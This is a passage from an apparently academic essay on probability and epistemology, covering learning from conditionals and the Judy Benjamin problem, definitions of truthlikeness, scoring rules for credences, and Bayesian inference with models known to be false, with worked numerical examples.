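The philosopher Ernest Adams argued in 1965 that "the term 'true' has no clear ordinary sense as applied to conditionals". *Dynamic probabilistic entailment* describes his view as giving conditionals assertability conditions rather than truth conditions, with P(B | A) measuring how assertable "if A, then B" is. On this view, someone who is 75 percent confident that the organisers will cancel the match if it rains has a credence of 0.75 in cancellation on the supposition of rain, rather than a credence of 0.75 that the conditional is true.

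Adams's view makes Lewis's result unsurprising, but it fits poorly with how people judge conditionals in hindsight. If it rains and the organisers cancel, people naturally say that the friend was right, and Adams himself granted that they feel compelled to call the conditional verified. His theory also gives no probability to sentences that combine several conditionals, such as "if it rains they will cancel, and if it stays dry they will play".

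A three-valued theory can cover such combinations, but Schwarz, in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, thinks it must give a wrong result somewhere. With de Finetti's rule for "and", the combined sentence about rain and dry weather can never be true, because one half is always void. Égré and colleagues choose a rule that ignores a void half, so the sentence is true if it rains and the organisers cancel. But their rule also makes "either it will rain or it won't, and if it rains they will cancel" true on every dry day, which gives it a probability of 0.90. The original conditional has a probability of 0.75, so adding a logical truth has raised the probability.

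Égré and colleagues accept that a conjunction can be more probable than one of its parts. They defend this by pointing out that a bet on a conditional together with a second claim can win when a bet on the conditional alone would be called off. That is reasonable if the second claim is risky, but if it is a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", it's hard to see what the bettor has achieved by being right about it.

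### Learning that A guarantees B

People learn from conditionals whether or not conditionals have truth values. Suppose a reliable organiser says they will definitely cancel the match if it rains. This at least rules out the worlds in which it rains and the match goes ahead. If rain had probability 0.40 and those worlds had probability 0.10, the probability of rain falls to 0.30/0.90, or about 0.33.

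Douven and Romeijn think such a fall is sometimes absurd, and give an example in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*. Sarah and her sister Marian plan to have sunset drinks at a hotel, indoors if it rains. Marian phones the hotel, learns that a wedding party will occupy the indoor area if it rains, and tells Sarah: "If it rains tomorrow, we cannot have sundowners at the Westcliff." Sarah should give up hope of having drinks there if it rains, but she has no reason to think rain less likely.

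Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, reply that Sarah learns not only the conditional but also that something will keep them from sitting indoors if it rains. She considers this obstacle independent of the weather. Suppose she had credence 0.4 in rain and 0.1 in the obstacle, and was sure they would have drinks unless both occurred. If she only rules out the worlds with both rain and drinks, her credence in rain drops to 0.04/0.64, or about 0.06. If she also conditionalizes on the obstacle, it returns to 0.4.

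The obstacle is a catch-all like the gardener's, since Sarah need not know that the obstacle is a wedding. The reply seems to work, and it shows how much the answer depends on what Marian did. If Marian had learned only that rain and drinks would not both happen, perhaps from a fortune teller who is never wrong, Sarah would have good reason to expect a dry evening.

### The Judy Benjamin problem

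Most conditionals don't guarantee their consequent, even when the condition holds. *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) takes an example from the film *Private Benjamin*. During war games, Judy Benjamin's patrol gets lost in a swamp. Half of the swamp belongs to her own Blue Army and half to the Red Army, and each half has a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. She gives a credence of 1/4 to being in each Red area and 1/2 to being in Blue territory. An officer then tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in its Headquarters area.

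The message rules out no area, so she cannot conditionalize by removing one. It also does not supply all the credences that Jeffrey's rule requires. If r is her new credence in Red, then her credence must be r/4 in Red Second Company, 3r/4 in Red Headquarters and 1 − r in Blue, but the message does not fix r.

One proposal is to change the credences as little as possible. A common measure of the change is relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which adds up

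new credence · log(new credence / old credence)

over the areas. Minimising it gives the same answer as conditionalization when a person learns a proposition for certain, and the same answer as Jeffrey's rule when the new credences cover every possibility. For Judy the total is

r·log(2r) + (1 − r)·log(2(1 − r)) + 0.131·r.

The first two terms measure the shift between Red and Blue, and their sum is lowest at r = 1/2. The last term measures the change inside Red and shrinks as she gives Red less credence. The total is lowest at r ≈ 0.468, which gives credences of 0.117 in Red Second Company, 0.351 in Red Headquarters and 0.532 in Blue.

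Judy has become more confident that she is in friendly territory, although the officer only told her what to expect if she is not. Van Fraassen joked that this seemed like wishful thinking. Given her starting credences, any message of this form would raise her credence in Blue unless the officer said the two Red areas were equally likely. If he had favoured Second Company by 3 to 1 instead, her credence in Blue would also have risen to 0.532. So if Judy knows that he is about to send one of these two messages, she can predict the rise before he speaks. This violates Reflection, the principle that current credences should be an average of possible later ones. McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, also finds this violation, but still prefers the method to leaving Blue unchanged.

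P. M. Williams gave the best defence of the rise by considering what happens as the officer's figure approaches 1. At 1, Judy learns that she is not in Red Second Company, and conditionalizing on that raises the probability of Blue to 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. If that probability should change smoothly with the officer's figure, it must start to rise before the figure reaches 1.

### Keeping Blue at one half

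Douven and Romeijn argue that Jeffrey's rule can solve the problem. They assume that the message is irrelevant to whether Judy is in Red, so her credence in Red should stay at 1/2. Her new credences are then 1/8 in Red Second Company, 3/8 in Red Headquarters and 1/2 in Blue, and Jeffrey's rule determines the rest of her credences. They deny that Williams's limiting case supports a rise in her credence in Blue, because the sundowners example shows that even a guarantee can leave the credence in A unchanged.

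This answer is clear, but it assumes what is in dispute. Douven and Romeijn do not apply it to every conditional. In another of their examples, Kate thinks that Henry may have robbed a jeweller but doubts that he could shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. Kate becomes more confident that Henry is not the robber, and her credence that he shot the jeweller stays the same. For cases between these extremes, Douven and Romeijn let people weight each possibility by how reluctant they are to change its probability. They suggest that choosing the weights may be a skill with no further rule behind it.

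Eva and colleagues want a single rule, and derive it from accuracy. They assume that Jeffrey's rule is correct, and that a person should adopt whichever credences satisfy the new constraint and have the lowest expected inaccuracy by the old ones. Only the logarithmic score fits both assumptions in their framework. It sets the penalty at minus the logarithm of the credence in what turns out to be true. By Judy's old credences, the expected penalty is

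−¼·log(r/4) − ¼·log(3r/4) − ½·log(1 − r).

Apart from a constant, this equals −½·(log r + log(1 − r)), which is lowest at r = 1/2. It follows, without a separate assumption, that the probability of Blue stays at 1/2. Doing the same calculation with the Brier score over the four areas would raise it to about 0.56. Eva and colleagues reject the Brier score here because minimising it conflicts with Jeffrey's rule.

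The three approaches give different credences in Blue as the officer's figure rises:

| Officer's figure for Red Headquarters | Minimising relative entropy | Douven and Romeijn | Eva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7/8 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The last column contains a jump because Eva and colleagues accept ordinary conditionalization when the conditional is a guarantee. They reply that a figure of 1 rules out a possibility, while a lower figure only redistributes credence. That is true, but it is odd that a change from 0.9999 to 1 should matter so much more to Judy than a change from 0.5 to 0.9999.

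Their rule also needs an added constraint in other cases. Suppose a scientist, Lena, is confident that an experiment will have a certain result. She then learns that one of her theories makes this result likely, when she had thought the opposite. She should become more confident in the theory, but the rule by itself would leave the theory's probability unchanged. Eva and colleagues therefore say that Lena must first interpret the message in light of her other beliefs, and add the constraint that the theory's probability should rise. If Judy likewise adds the constraint that Red stays at 1/2, every distance measure in the family they consider gives the same answer, and the argument from accuracy is no longer needed. Günther and Trpin argue in *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals* (2022) that this strategy is neither very general nor always rational.

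### How the officer knows

Judy could instead conditionalize on the fact that the officer sent this message. Grove (2013), in *Probability Update*, argues that simple conditionalization can then solve the problem and agree with intuition. According to *Updating Probabilities*, each of the two Blue areas stays at 1/4 in this richer model. But that result depends on how the officer came by his information. Each of these sources would justify his figure of 3/4:

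| How the officer knows | Red Second Company | Red Headquarters | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the patrols that stray into Red, three in four end up in the Headquarters area | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| A lookout in Red Second Company, who would have had a 2/3 chance of spotting the patrol there, has seen nobody | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| A lookout reports movement in Red Headquarters, which is three times as likely if the patrol is there as if it is anywhere else | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

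An officer with a lookout's report would have left out something Judy needs to know. This bears on Anubav Vasudevan's defence of relative entropy. As *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (McCutcheon, 2019) describes it, the method amounts to Judy charitably assuming that the officer's report omits nothing relevant. Without some such assumption, the conditional does not determine her credence in Blue. The most natural reading of the story is probably that the officer knows something about Red territory and nothing about the patrol, which favours a credence of 1/2.

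Conditionalizing on the message also lets Judy avoid the dispute over truth values. It is either true or false that the officer said "if you are in Red, you are probably in Headquarters", whether or not the conditional itself can be true. But she then needs credences about what he would have said in each area, and a soldier who cannot read her map may have no idea how he gets his information.

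## What is nearness to the truth, and does probability respect it?

The solar system has 8 planets. The claims that it has 9 and that it has 9 billion are both false, so both have the truth value 0, but the first is much closer to the truth. The standard betting and accuracy arguments for probabilism don't take this difference into account. Philosophers have been trying to define closeness to the truth since the 1960s, and they disagree about whether a defender of probabilism can accommodate it.

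### Close to the truth or likely to be true

*Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth* (Vassend 2016) defines a claim as approximately true if its distance from the truth, on some measure, is within a chosen threshold. There are eight planets, so if an error of up to two is acceptable, "there are 7 planets", "there are 9" and "there are 10" are all approximately true, although they contradict one another. Truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, compares how close claims are to the truth. "There are 10" is less truthlike than the other two, whatever the threshold.

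A claim can be probable without being close to the truth. "The solar system has zero or more planets" is certain to be true, but an astronomer learns nothing from it. "There are 9 planets" has a probability near zero for anyone who knows there are eight, yet it is a better answer to the question of how many there are. The philosopher Karl Popper emphasised this difference. A more informative claim can be false in more ways, so someone who looks only for probable claims will end up with uninformative ones.

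People can still use probabilities to estimate truthlikeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed taking the average closeness of a claim over the possible answers, weighted by the credence in each:

expected closeness of A = P(C₁)·(closeness of A if C₁ is true) + P(C₂)·(closeness of A if C₂ is true) + …

Suppose an astronomer has credences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 that a distant star has 7, 8 or 9 planets, respectively. The answer "8" is the least likely to be right, but its expected error is 0.8 planets, compared with 1.0 for each of the others.

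### Popper's definition

Popper thought that most scientific theories, including the best ones, are false, and he wanted to explain how scientists could still make progress by replacing one false theory with another. In 1963 he proposed that theory A is at least as close to the truth as theory B if A implies every true sentence that B implies, and B implies every false sentence that A implies. A is closer if it also implies a truth that B does not, or if B implies a falsehood that A does not.

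In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*, give a two-step proof that also works for the planets example. Let A be "there are 9 planets" and B be "there are 9 billion planets".

Suppose first that A implies a truth that B does not, such as "there are fewer than a hundred planets". Because A is false, it also implies some falsehood, such as "there are more than eight planets". A therefore implies "there are more than eight planets and fewer than a hundred", which is false. B does not imply this, because B does not imply that there are fewer than a hundred. So A also implies a falsehood that B does not, and A is not closer to the truth than B by Popper's definition.

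Suppose instead that B implies a falsehood that A does not, such as "there are at least a million planets". The material conditional "if there are more than eight planets, there are at least a million" is true, because there are not more than eight. B implies this conditional, but A does not. A implies that there are more than eight planets, so if it also implied the conditional, it would imply that there are at least a million. So B implies a truth that A does not, and again A is not closer to the truth than B.

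Popper then considered comparing only the true consequences. But a false theory would then count as closer to the truth if someone simply added to it. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" implies every truth that "there are nine planets" does and some further ones, so it would count as closer. Other philosophers have kept Popper's approach but count only relevant consequences, which excludes artificial ones like the conditional about a million planets. They have not agreed on what makes a consequence relevant.

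### Similarity between worlds

Tichý and Risto Hilpinen started instead from how similar possible worlds are to the actual one. Suppose the weather can be hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, which gives eight kinds of world. The actual weather is hot, rainy and windy. The distance of a world from the truth is the number of these three features that differ. A claim that leaves something open allows several worlds, and one simple proposal is to average their distances:

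| Claim | Errors in each world it allows | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Hot, rainy and still | 1 | 1 |
| Hot or cold | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Cold and dry | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 3 |

These rankings look sensible. They place the false forecast "hot, rainy and still" closer to the truth than the empty claim "hot or cold", which Popper's definition could not do.

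Averaging also gives "hot or dry" the same score as "hot or cold", 1.5, even though both are true and "hot or dry" says more. Niiniluoto prefers a measure that always ranks the more informative of two truths higher. It averages the smallest error and the sum of all the errors. This gives 3.5 for "cold and dry" and 3 for "cold, dry and still", so adding a third mistake counts as bringing the forecast closer to the truth. No measure is generally accepted, and some critics think that nothing objective could settle the choice.

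### The same weather in other words

Miller raised a more basic objection, which is that the ranking depends on the words people use to describe the worlds. Call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Someone can describe all eight worlds using only "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan". The actual weather has all three features, but the order of the forecasts is reversed:

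| Forecast | In the new terms | Errors in the old terms | Errors in the new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 3 | 1 |

Objecting that the new terms are artificial combinations of the old ones doesn't help, because someone who grew up with the new terms could define "rainy" as "either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan" and make the same objection to it.

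One reply is that only some terms match real divisions in nature, so people should count errors only in those terms. Critics answer that nobody could then estimate truthlikeness without first knowing which terms they are. For example, if someone learns only that it is raining, "cold, rainy and windy" must be closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy" in the old terms, but not in the new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people might also find evidence about which terms match real divisions, for instance by checking which features are involved in causes and effects.

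Tichý replied that the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities, because a possibility is partly defined by which others are next to it. This removes the contradiction, but it has the implausible consequence that two groups of forecasters could look at the same sky and make what seems to be the same forecast, with one group close to the truth and the other far from it.

A more modest answer is that the errors worth counting depend on what the forecast is for. Most people need to know about rain whether or not it is hot, but a grower whose crop fails in hot, dry weather and in cold, wet weather has good reason to care whether the weather is Minnesotan. This answer is enough for choosing between forecasts, but Popper wanted to say that science gets closer to the truth, not just closer for some purpose.

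Credences don't have this problem, because a credence of 0.3 in a set of worlds is still 0.3 when those worlds are redescribed. The probability axioms require only that the worlds be distinguishable, and don't specify which ones are close to each other.

### Distance between probabilities

A statistical hypothesis gives a probability to each possible outcome, so measuring its closeness to the truth means comparing those probabilities with the true ones. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also measures how far Judy Benjamin's new credences are from her old ones. If the true probabilities are q and the hypothesis gives p, the divergence is

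q(x₁)·log(q(x₁)/p(x₁)) + q(x₂)·log(q(x₂)/p(x₂)) + … , with one term for each outcome.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a hypothesis from the truth is the average amount, per observation, by which the logarithm of the true probability of what happens exceeds the logarithm of the probability the hypothesis gives it. It is zero if the hypothesis is exactly right and positive otherwise.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. The hypotheses that it lands heads 50 percent and 90 percent of the time are both off by 20 percentage points, but their divergences from the truth are 0.082 and 0.154 (using natural logarithms). The 90 percent hypothesis is further away because it gives tails a probability of only 10 percent, when tails come up 30 percent of the time. The hypothesis that the coin always lands heads is infinitely far away, since it gives probability 0 to something that happens.

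Renaming the outcomes does not change the divergence, because the formula does not depend on whether outcomes resemble each other. A forecaster who gives probabilities to the eight kinds of weather gets the same result in both vocabularies. But if a star certainly has 8 planets, a hypothesis that gives probability 1/2 to 8 and 1/2 to 9 also has the same divergence as one that gives 1/2 to 8 and 1/2 to 14.

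The divergence also depends on which observations people make. A straight line may predict rainfall well from ordinary air pressures and badly from extreme ones, so its distance from the truth depends on how often extreme pressures occur in the data. Vassend sees little reason to assume that one measure suits every context.

### What survives deduction

If the premises of a valid argument are exactly true, so is the conclusion. But if the premises are only approximately true, the conclusion may not be even approximately true. "There are 7 planets" and "there are 9 planets" are both nearly right, but they contradict each other, so in classical logic they jointly imply every statement.

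Richard Ngo's example of the spherical Earth shows how small errors in premises can lead to a large error in a conclusion. It is roughly true that the Earth is a sphere, but Ngo points out that this seems to imply there are no mountains. A spherical model gives the distances from the Earth's centre to the top of Everest and to the sea at the same latitude with errors of less than half a percent each. But it puts the difference between these distances at zero, which is an error of 100 percent, since Everest rises 8.8 kilometres above the sea.

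David Chapman describes a different failure in Meaningness. Someone who knows only that "all ravens are black" is sort of true can't conclude anything about a particular raven, such as Huginn, because it may be one of the few magenta ones.

High probability does survive deduction, within limits. Ernest Adams, the philosopher who denied that conditionals have ordinary truth values, showed that the improbability of a valid conclusion is never greater than the sum of the improbabilities of the premises:

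1 − P(C) ≤ (1 − P(A₁)) + (1 − P(A₂)) + … + (1 − P(Aₙ)).

This is because in any world where the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false too. The total probability of the worlds where some premise is false cannot exceed the sum of the premises' improbabilities.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.98 that Huginn is a raven and 0.99 in the material conditional "if Huginn is a raven, he is black". Their credence that Huginn is black must then be at least 0.97. With many premises, this lower bound can fall to 0. In a lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.99 of losing, but the probability that every ticket will lose is 0.

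Adams's bound is not useful for Ngo's and Chapman's premises, because those premises are almost certainly false when read exactly. Anyone who has heard of a magenta raven should give "all ravens are black" a probability of 0, and the bound then allows the conclusion any probability. Using the bound requires replacing the rough generalisation with something probable, as in the conditional about Huginn.

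Errors in quantities sometimes obey a similar rule. If a journey has three legs and each stated time is wrong by at most 3 minutes, the total is wrong by at most 9. But in other calculations, a tiny error in the input can change the result enormously. So with approximate truth, how much the error grows depends on the particular inference, whereas under Adams's bound each premise contributes at most its own improbability, whatever the argument is about.

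### Should people judge models instead of propositions?

Ngo concludes that people should judge how close whole models are to the truth, rather than individual propositions. "In the spherical model, every point on the surface is equally far from the centre" is exactly true, but how well the model fits the Earth is a separate question. Ngo would say that it fits better than a flat model, and is useful for astronomical calculations but terrible for deciding where to ski. He also argues that general relativity cannot be entirely true because it conflicts with quantum mechanics, but that it would be absurd to call it false. Newton's mechanics is further from the truth, and Aristotle's is further still.

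This does stop anyone from deducing that there are no mountains, because the deduction stays inside the model. But Abram Demski doubts that models and propositions are alternatives. A model made of differential equations is a set of propositions, and even the bits of a computer program can be treated as propositions. Ngo replied that he objects only to describing complicated parts of reality with propositions, not to describing a model with them. He admitted some tension in this position, since most models come with a way of matching their variables to things in the world, which people can use to form propositions such as "the real temperature is approximately the value of this variable".

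A reader of Ngo's essay suggested asking more precise questions about the Earth, such as whether every point on its surface is within a given percentage of the average distance from the centre. Ngo replied that the spherical and ellipsoidal models are wrong in different ways, and that scientists who test such details are mostly trying to build a better model rather than choose between those two. That seems right about how scientists find new theories, but it doesn't explain what makes one existing model closer to the truth than another.

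Ngo acknowledges that he cannot define degrees of truth for models. His examples suggest that a single scale may not exist, since an astronomer and a skier would rank a globe and a contour map of the Alps differently. Miller's objection also applies to models, because people still have to decide which features to compare. An exact statement of how a model fits is also often an ordinary proposition. For example, "The spherical model gives every distance from the centre to the surface to within half a percent" is true, and a person can have a credence in it. Ngo has a good case for keeping a model's claims separate from claims about its fit, but a much weaker one for giving up propositions.

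### Do accuracy scores reward near misses?

According to the accuracy argument, incoherent credences are needlessly far from the truth, where distance from the truth is the distance between credences and truth values. Joyce's condition of Extensionality rules out extra credit for a false answer that is nearly right. Someone who is certain there are 9 planets therefore gets the same Brier score as someone who is certain there are 9 billion.

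Joyce considered this objection in the case of Kepler and Copernicus. Kepler's belief that the Earth's orbit is an ellipse was not exactly true, but it was more accurate than the belief that the orbit is a circle. Joyce replied that Kepler's advantage lay in other opinions his belief supported, such as that the Earth's distance from the sun varies with the seasons. On this view, a score that covers all of a person's opinions will reward closeness to the truth without a separate rule for it.

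Oddie, in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, rejects the idea that ordinary scores can reward closeness like this. Suppose there could be from 1 to 8 planets, and there are actually 8. These numbers form 256 possible lists, counting the empty one, and each list has a matching claim that the true number is on it. Someone certain that the number is 7 is right about a claim if its list contains both 7 and 8, or neither. Adding or removing 7 always changes whether they are right, so they are right about exactly half of the claims, or 128. Someone certain that the number is 1 is also right about 128, even though 7 is closer to 8. The first person's correct belief that there are at least six planets is offset by the second's correct belief that there are either one or eight.

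Greaves and Wallace suggested giving some claims more weight than others. "There are at least six planets" seems more important than "there are either one or eight". The ranked probability score, which weather forecasters use, takes this idea a long way. It adds up Brier penalties only for claims of the form "the number is at most n":

| Credences when the true number is 8 | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
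|---|---|---|
| Half on 8, half on 9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Half on 8, half on 14 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| All on 9 | 2 | 1 |
| All on 14 | 2 | 6 |

Someone with half their credence on 8 and half on 9 has a credence of 0.5 that the number is at most 8. This credence should be 1, because the number is 8, so the penalty is 0.25. Their credences in the other "at most" claims are correct. Someone with half on 8 and half on 14 gets six penalties of 0.25, one for each claim from "at most 8" to "at most 13".

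By the ranked score, being certain of 9 is better than an even split between 8 and 14, although someone certain of 9 gives the truth, 8, no credence. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the credences are for. If eight guests are coming to dinner, a host who is certain of nine will put out one chair too many. If the last digit of a safe's code is 8, someone who is certain that it is 9 will never open the safe. Douven's *Scoring in Context* likewise argues that once hypotheses can approximate the truth to different degrees, the right way to assess credences depends heavily on context.

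### Oddie's objection to proper scores

The accuracy argument usually relies on proper scores. A score is proper if people with coherent credences always expect their own credences to do at least as well as any others. The ranked probability score is proper because it is a sum of Brier penalties.

Oddie argues that no proper score can respect truthlikeness. Under his main principle, Proximity, someone who spreads their credence over several answers should not become less accurate by becoming certain of the one closest to the truth. Oddie shows that a wide class of proper scores violates this principle even for a question with only four possible answers. If Proximity is part of what accuracy means, then proper scores do not measure accuracy, and the accuracy argument for probabilism loses one of its premises.

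Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, thinks that Proximity is too strong. In one example, the number of planets is between 1 and 5 and the truth is 3. One person is certain there are 4, and another has a credence of 0.5 in 2 and 0.5 in 4. Both give all their credence to answers that are off by one. By Proximity, the second person cannot be more accurate than the first, but the ranked score penalizes the second by 0.5 and the first by 1.

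The reason is easier to see from another way of writing the ranked score:

ranked score = (average distance from the truth) − ½·(average distance between two answers drawn at random from the person's credences).

The average distance from the truth is 1 for both people. The score subtracts nothing from this penalty for the person who is certain of 4, because two draws from their credences are always the same. The other person's draws are 1 apart on average, so the score subtracts half of that, leaving a penalty of 0.5. The score therefore rewards people for spreading out their credence as well as for nearness to the truth.

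The average distance from the truth would satisfy Proximity on its own, but it is not a proper score. The astronomer with credences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in 7, 8 and 9 planets would expect a penalty of 0.96 for keeping those credences, and 0.8 for becoming certain of 8. They would expect to score best by becoming certain of the answer they think least likely, without any new evidence. This is a strong reason to keep the second part of the formula.

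Schoenfield gives a practical defense of the reward for spreading credence out, since people often don't know what decisions they will face. Suppose a bookmaker offers two bets to each person in her example, one that there are at least 4 planets and one that there are at most 2. Each bet pays 1 if it wins, and the bookmaker picks each price at random between 0 and 1. Both bets will lose. The person who is certain of 4 buys the first bet at any price and loses 0.50 on average. The other person buys each bet only if its price is below 0.50, and loses 0.125 on average on each, or 0.25 in total. Dunn also thinks that how evenly a person spreads their credence is relevant to accuracy.

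In place of Proximity, Schoenfield proposes that the person whose credences are closer to the truth should score better if everything else is equal. Suppose it is in fact hot and rainy, and two forecasters have these credences:

| Weather | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Hot and rainy | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hot and dry | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cold and dry | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cold and rainy | 0 | 0 |

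Both forecasters have a Brier score of 0.62 over these four kinds of weather. Adding the penalties for "it is hot" and "it is rainy" raises the totals to 0.99 for the first forecaster and 1.23 for the second. This expanded score is still proper, and it is better for the forecaster who gave more credence to the false possibility nearer the truth. Schoenfield proves that a score based on the Brier score always ranks forecasters this way when their credences differ only by a swap between two worlds and the more distant world contains every error of the nearer one plus at least one more.

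This answers Oddie's claim that proper scores cannot reward truthlikeness at all. But it doesn't show that they reward only truthlikeness, and spreading credence evenly over false answers doesn't obviously bring someone closer to the truth. A defender of probabilism who accepts Schoenfield's answer therefore has to say that accuracy includes more than closeness to the truth. Miller's objection also returns, because which near misses are rewarded depends on which extra claims are scored. A forecaster who scored "it is hot" and "it is Minnesotan" would reward different near misses from one who scored "it is hot" and "it is rainy".

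### When a true discovery leads further away

Don Fallis and Peter Lewis objected to the Brier score because ruling out a false hypothesis can make it worse. Suppose the true number is 8, and someone has credences of 1/7 in 8, 3/7 in 9 and 3/7 in 14. If they learn that the number is not 14, their credences become 1/4 in 8 and 3/4 in 9. Their credence in the truth rises, but so does their Brier penalty, from 1.10 to 1.13. Dunn replies in part that Fallis and Lewis ignore that some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others.

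The ranked score shows why this matters:

| What the person learns | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.10 | 1.65 |
| The number is not 14 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| The number is not 9 | 1.13 | 3.38 |

Ruling out 14 lowers the ranked penalty because it moves credence from a distant answer to closer ones. When 9 is ruled out instead, most of its credence moves to 14, and the penalty doubles. In both cases the person has learned something true and conditionalized correctly. Before learning whether the number was 9, they would still have expected finding out to improve their score, because both scores are proper.

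## What does the probability of a hypothesis known to be false mean?

Statisticians often compare hypotheses when they already know that none is exactly right, unlike in the planets examples, where one of the possible answers was. As George Box put it, all models are wrong, but some are useful. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, say that every model now used in social science is false, and that an analyst with enough data could reject any of them.

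Bayes' theorem requires the credences in rival hypotheses to add up to 1, as if one of them were certain to be true. Someone who knows they are all false should give each a credence of 0, which no evidence could raise. In practice, statisticians give such hypotheses positive probabilities, update them and publish the results. Vassend's "interpretive problem" is the question of what the published numbers mean.

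Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis does not help. Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, points out that an honest statistician would have to assign it nearly all the probability, leaving almost none for comparing the others.

### A real mass and an imaginary slope

Some false models cause no problem of interpretation. Suppose the sender of a parcel assumes that a scale's errors follow a bell curve. No real scale's errors follow one exactly, since a bell curve gives some probability even to an error of a tonne. But the parcel does have a mass, so "The parcel weighs between 1.9 and 2.1 kilograms" is true or false, and the sender can have an ordinary credence in it. If the error model is bad, the credence may be badly wrong, but its meaning is clear. According to Vassend, Box therefore recommended using non-Bayesian tests to find a good enough model,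 and Bayesian inference to estimate its parameters.

Vassend's example of the serious case is a forecaster who predicts rain from air pressure with a straight line. Suppose the model makes rainfall proportional to the fall in pressure, apart from random errors, so that the only unknown is the slope, in millimetres of rain per 10 hectopascals. Suppose also that the real relation is curved:

| Fall in pressure (hectopascals) | Actual average rain (mm) | Slope 1 predicts | Slope 2 predicts | Slope 3 predicts |
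|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 30 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Each slope is exactly right for only one of the three sizes of rainfall. The weather has no single true slope, so a probability of 0.6 for slope 2 is not a credence in any fact about rain. The result looks just like the sender's because both calculations produce a curve of probabilities over the values of a quantity, but only the parcel's mass exists outside the model.

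Linguists face the same difficulty when they draw family trees of languages. These trees assume that a language splits instantly and that its descendants never affect each other again. English borrowed words from French long after their ancestors had separated, so no such tree is literally true. Linguists still calculate which tree is most probable.

### Doing without the probability that a model is true

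Gelman and Shalizi accept that most statisticians' prior belief in the whole set of hypotheses is "not 1 but 0". They conclude that the prior, the probabilities a statistician starts with, need not represent anybody's beliefs. They see it as more like a regularisation device, a term that makes an estimate less sensitive to the details of the data.

The rain figures show how this works. Suppose the forecaster has one observation of each size of fall, with the rainfalls in the table. The slope with the smallest total squared error is 36/14, or about 2.57. Now suppose the forecaster uses a bell-curve prior for the slope, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and assumes that errors in rainfall have a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. The most probable slope α is then the one that minimises

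(1 − α)² + (4 − 2α)² + (9 − 3α)² + 4α²,

which is 2. The last term comes from the prior and pulls the estimate towards 0. A forecaster might include it to stop a few freak storms from swinging the estimate, without believing anything about a true slope.

Gelman and Shalizi rely on checking a model rather than on the probability that it is true. They generate artificial data from the fitted model and see whether the real data look similar. In the rain example, rainfalls generated from the model would scatter evenly around the line. The real rainfalls are below the line after small drops in pressure and above it after large ones, which suggests that the relationship is curved.

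They developed their own model of American voting this way. The first version let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income affected votes equally everywhere. Graphs showed that it fitted badly, so they let the effect of income vary by state. They learned that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election they had to change the model again. They never calculated the probability that any version was true. In the blog post *Not everyone’s aware of falsificationist Bayes* (2017), Gelman describes Bayesian inference as working out what assumptions imply, so that people can find faults in them.

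Vassend calls the appeal to regularisation "an admission of defeat", because it leaves the probabilities without a meaning. That seems too harsh for the voting study, where the probabilities only had to produce testable predictions. The complaint is fairer in the case of the linguists, who want to know how strongly the evidence favours one tree over another. Gelman and Shalizi would tell them not to trust a numerical answer to that question.

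Another objection is that regularisation weakens the checks. The artificial data depend on the prior as well as the rest of the model, so if using the prior commits nobody to any claim, it is unclear what a mismatch refutes. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, largely grant this, writing that they lose an opportunity to refute by refusing to commit themselves. They also admit they have no complete account of when a mismatch is large enough to matter. The psychologist John Kruschke argues that the checking could be Bayesian, since judging whether two sets of data look alike is a kind of inference. Gelman and Shalizi think he may be right, but a Bayesian check would need a list of alternative models, and those would presumably be false too.

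### Odds without a true model

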